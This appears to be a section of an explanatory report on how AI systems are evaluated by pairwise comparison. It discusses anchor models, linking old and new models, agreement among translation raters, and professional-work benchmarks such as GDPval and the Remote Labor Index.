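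The benchmark's 750 prompts are too few to separate close rivals, even with the best anchor, which makes 61% of prompts informative. To detect that one model does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts, an evaluator needs 617 of them. That requires about 1,010 prompts in total with the best anchor and about 1,370 with o3 as the anchor.

The choice of anchor mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Switching from the worst anchor to the best raised the correlation with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. When judges compared all pairs, the correlations for the best and worst judges differed by 0.18. A trial with ten prompts was enough to identify the least informative anchors.

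Lopsided win rates also waste comparisons when the raters are human, and they waste more time, because a person may need an hour for one comparison. The sizes of the correlations may not carry over to human raters, because no person compared any of these answers with an anchor, and the human ranking came from votes on other prompts. People who read hundreds of answers from the same anchor model might also come to recognise its style and react to that.

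### When older models retire

An anchor is most useful when it is about as good as the systems under test, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to replace it as models improve. Each replacement adds a step to comparing old scores with new ones.

The same thing happens on a leaderboard without a fixed anchor. Developers retire older models, so new models are compared only with current ones. The estimated gap between an early model and a recent one then depends on a chain of comparisons through the models in between. If the chain has five links, each with a standard error of 0.20, the standard error of the whole gap is 0.45. If one link is based on only 25 close comparisons, its standard error is 0.40 and the total rises to 0.57. If a link is missing, the gap can't be estimated from the comparisons, as in any disconnected design.

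Matching the oldest model directly against the newest is an inefficient fix. If the newest wins 99% of the time, 100 comparisons estimate the gap in log-odds with a standard error of 1.0. Using 50 comparisons to match each of them against a model halfway between reduces the standard error to about 0.7. Old models of intermediate strength are therefore worth keeping available, even if nobody wants to use them.

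Chains also assume that strengths add up. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that language-model judges sometimes prefer X to the anchor and the anchor to Y, yet prefer Y to X. They expect these cases to average out over hundreds of prompts, but a change in what people ask may not. If users start asking harder questions and the linking model is weak at them, it will lose more often and the newer models will look stronger than they are.

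With a fixed set of prompts, the evaluator can save a retired model's answers and have raters compare them with new ones, much as exam boards rescore old essays. A leaderboard whose users write their own prompts can't do that, because the retired model never answered the new questions.

### Side by side in translation

If severity were the main reason raters disagree, comparisons should raise agreement a lot. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* tested professional translators in three settings. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations shown side by side, or simply said which of two was better. The same three people judged each translation in every setting. The table shows how well they agreed about which translation was better, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

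| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Asking people only to choose the better translation barely raised agreement. When they had scored both translations, the agreement measure used only which one each person scored better, so differences in severity had already cancelled out. Inconsistency and real disagreement remained, and direct comparisons do not remove them.

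Marking errors side by side helped more, at least for English–German. When two translations contained the same error, people who saw them together marked it in both far more often. For Chinese–English, this consistency rose from 27% to 68%, but it also rose from 27% to 47% for pairs of systems that nobody saw side by side. The researchers suggest that comparing translations sharpens people's standards in general. Or the translators may have become more practised, since they marked single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024. The researchers also say the gain in agreement among these experts was not significant.

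Choosing the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, but it produced more ties (16% to 19% of cases, compared with about 7%). All three settings ranked nine of the ten system pairs the same way, and the one reversal was not statistically significant. The cheapest setting therefore seems good enough if the only question is which system is better. In both side-by-side settings, agreement was highest for the shortest passages, so raters may agree less when comparing long reports.

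### A professional's work as the fixed comparison

A comparison is more informative when one side is a standard that readers already understand. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, compares AI outputs with the work of experienced professionals. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour.

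The experts' agreement score was 70.8%, with half credit when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Choosing at random between win, loss and tie would score 56%, so the experts agreed modestly more than chance. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's.

In that first evaluation, in 2025, experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, a model now far behind the frontier, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, so which model ranks higher depends partly on how much experts care about each quality. The experts may also have recognised some models, since OpenAI's often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

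Mazeika and colleagues use longer tasks in the Remote Labor Index. Its 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, took professionals 28.9 hours each on average. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and vote on whether it both meets the brief as well as the professional's work and would be acceptable to a reasonable client. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

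The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in the first evaluation, far more often than in GDPval, but almost all the work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time. The agreement was probably genuine, because many failures were obvious, such as corrupted files or videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. But it is weak evidence of how well evaluators agree on work that is nearly good enough. When they chose between two AI agents' work, or called a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the automation rate to fall as the work becomes more complex.

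The best automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), citing Anthropic's published comparisons, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November. Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, a difference of roughly one project.

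The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with a language model judge. The researchers set the judge's threshold so that it accepted roughly 3% of four older models' work, about as much as people had. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.3%. Calibrating on older work had not kept the judge's acceptance rates close to people's, though it still ranked the models in nearly the same order. One likely reason for the higher rates is that the judge didn't inspect the files as a client would. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that the picture did not show.

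### What a win rate near 100% still shows

Suppose a future system beats the professional on 99 of 100 tasks. A buyer learns that the system's true win rate on tasks of this kind is very likely above 94%, which is useful. But a developer learns little about whether the system is better than a rival that won 98. The professional is now too weak to be a good anchor for comparing the two systems, just as human translations are no longer the best work in many rating tests.

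Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their measure has no upper limit, because they can replace the professional's work with a stronger model's as the baseline. Results against the new baseline show how a system compares with the professional only if the two baselines are linked. The Bradley–Terry model links them by multiplying odds. If the new baseline beats the professional with odds of 9 to 1, and a newer system beats that baseline with odds of 3 to 1, the newer system is predicted to beat the professional 27 times out of 28, without anyone comparing the two directly. The prediction fails if experts prefer the baseline to the professional for its layout and the newer system to the baseline for its accuracy.

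A high win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with roughly 3% "catastrophic". In another 23%, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", so much of the losing work was good enough to use.

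### Better is not the same as good enough

A system can win every comparison without being good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that published the report. None of them, including the two at the top of the group's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for an employee. A direct comparison of those two would show which was better, but not that both fell short.

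Comparing outputs with a professional's work partly solves this problem, because someone once paid for that work, but the comparison supports claims only about similar tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI can take over whole professions.

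When evaluators are asked directly whether an output is acceptable, their severity affects the result again. One evaluator may imagine a stricter "reasonable client" than another does, and the Remote Labor Index has no separate option for work that is slightly worse than the professional's but still acceptable. A majority vote among three evaluators reduces the effect of one strict person, but it can't correct for a whole panel that is stricter than the previous one. A change of panel could easily explain a difference of a few percentage points, but it is very unlikely to explain a rise from 2.5% to 41.3%.

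Comparisons are usually the better method for choosing between two systems. They remove rater severity without a statistical model or anchor items, although raters who can't judge correctness will still choose badly. Evaluators deciding whether to rely on a system need a standard of acceptability, which they can build into the comparison. A panel of clients could pick a barely acceptable output for each task, and raters could then say whether each new output is better or worse than that one. Each rater's severity would cancel out, and the clients' standard would enter only when they pick the threshold outputs. A win rate near 100% would then be a useful result rather than a sign of a badly matched anchor. The main drawback is that somebody has to find or write a threshold output for every task.
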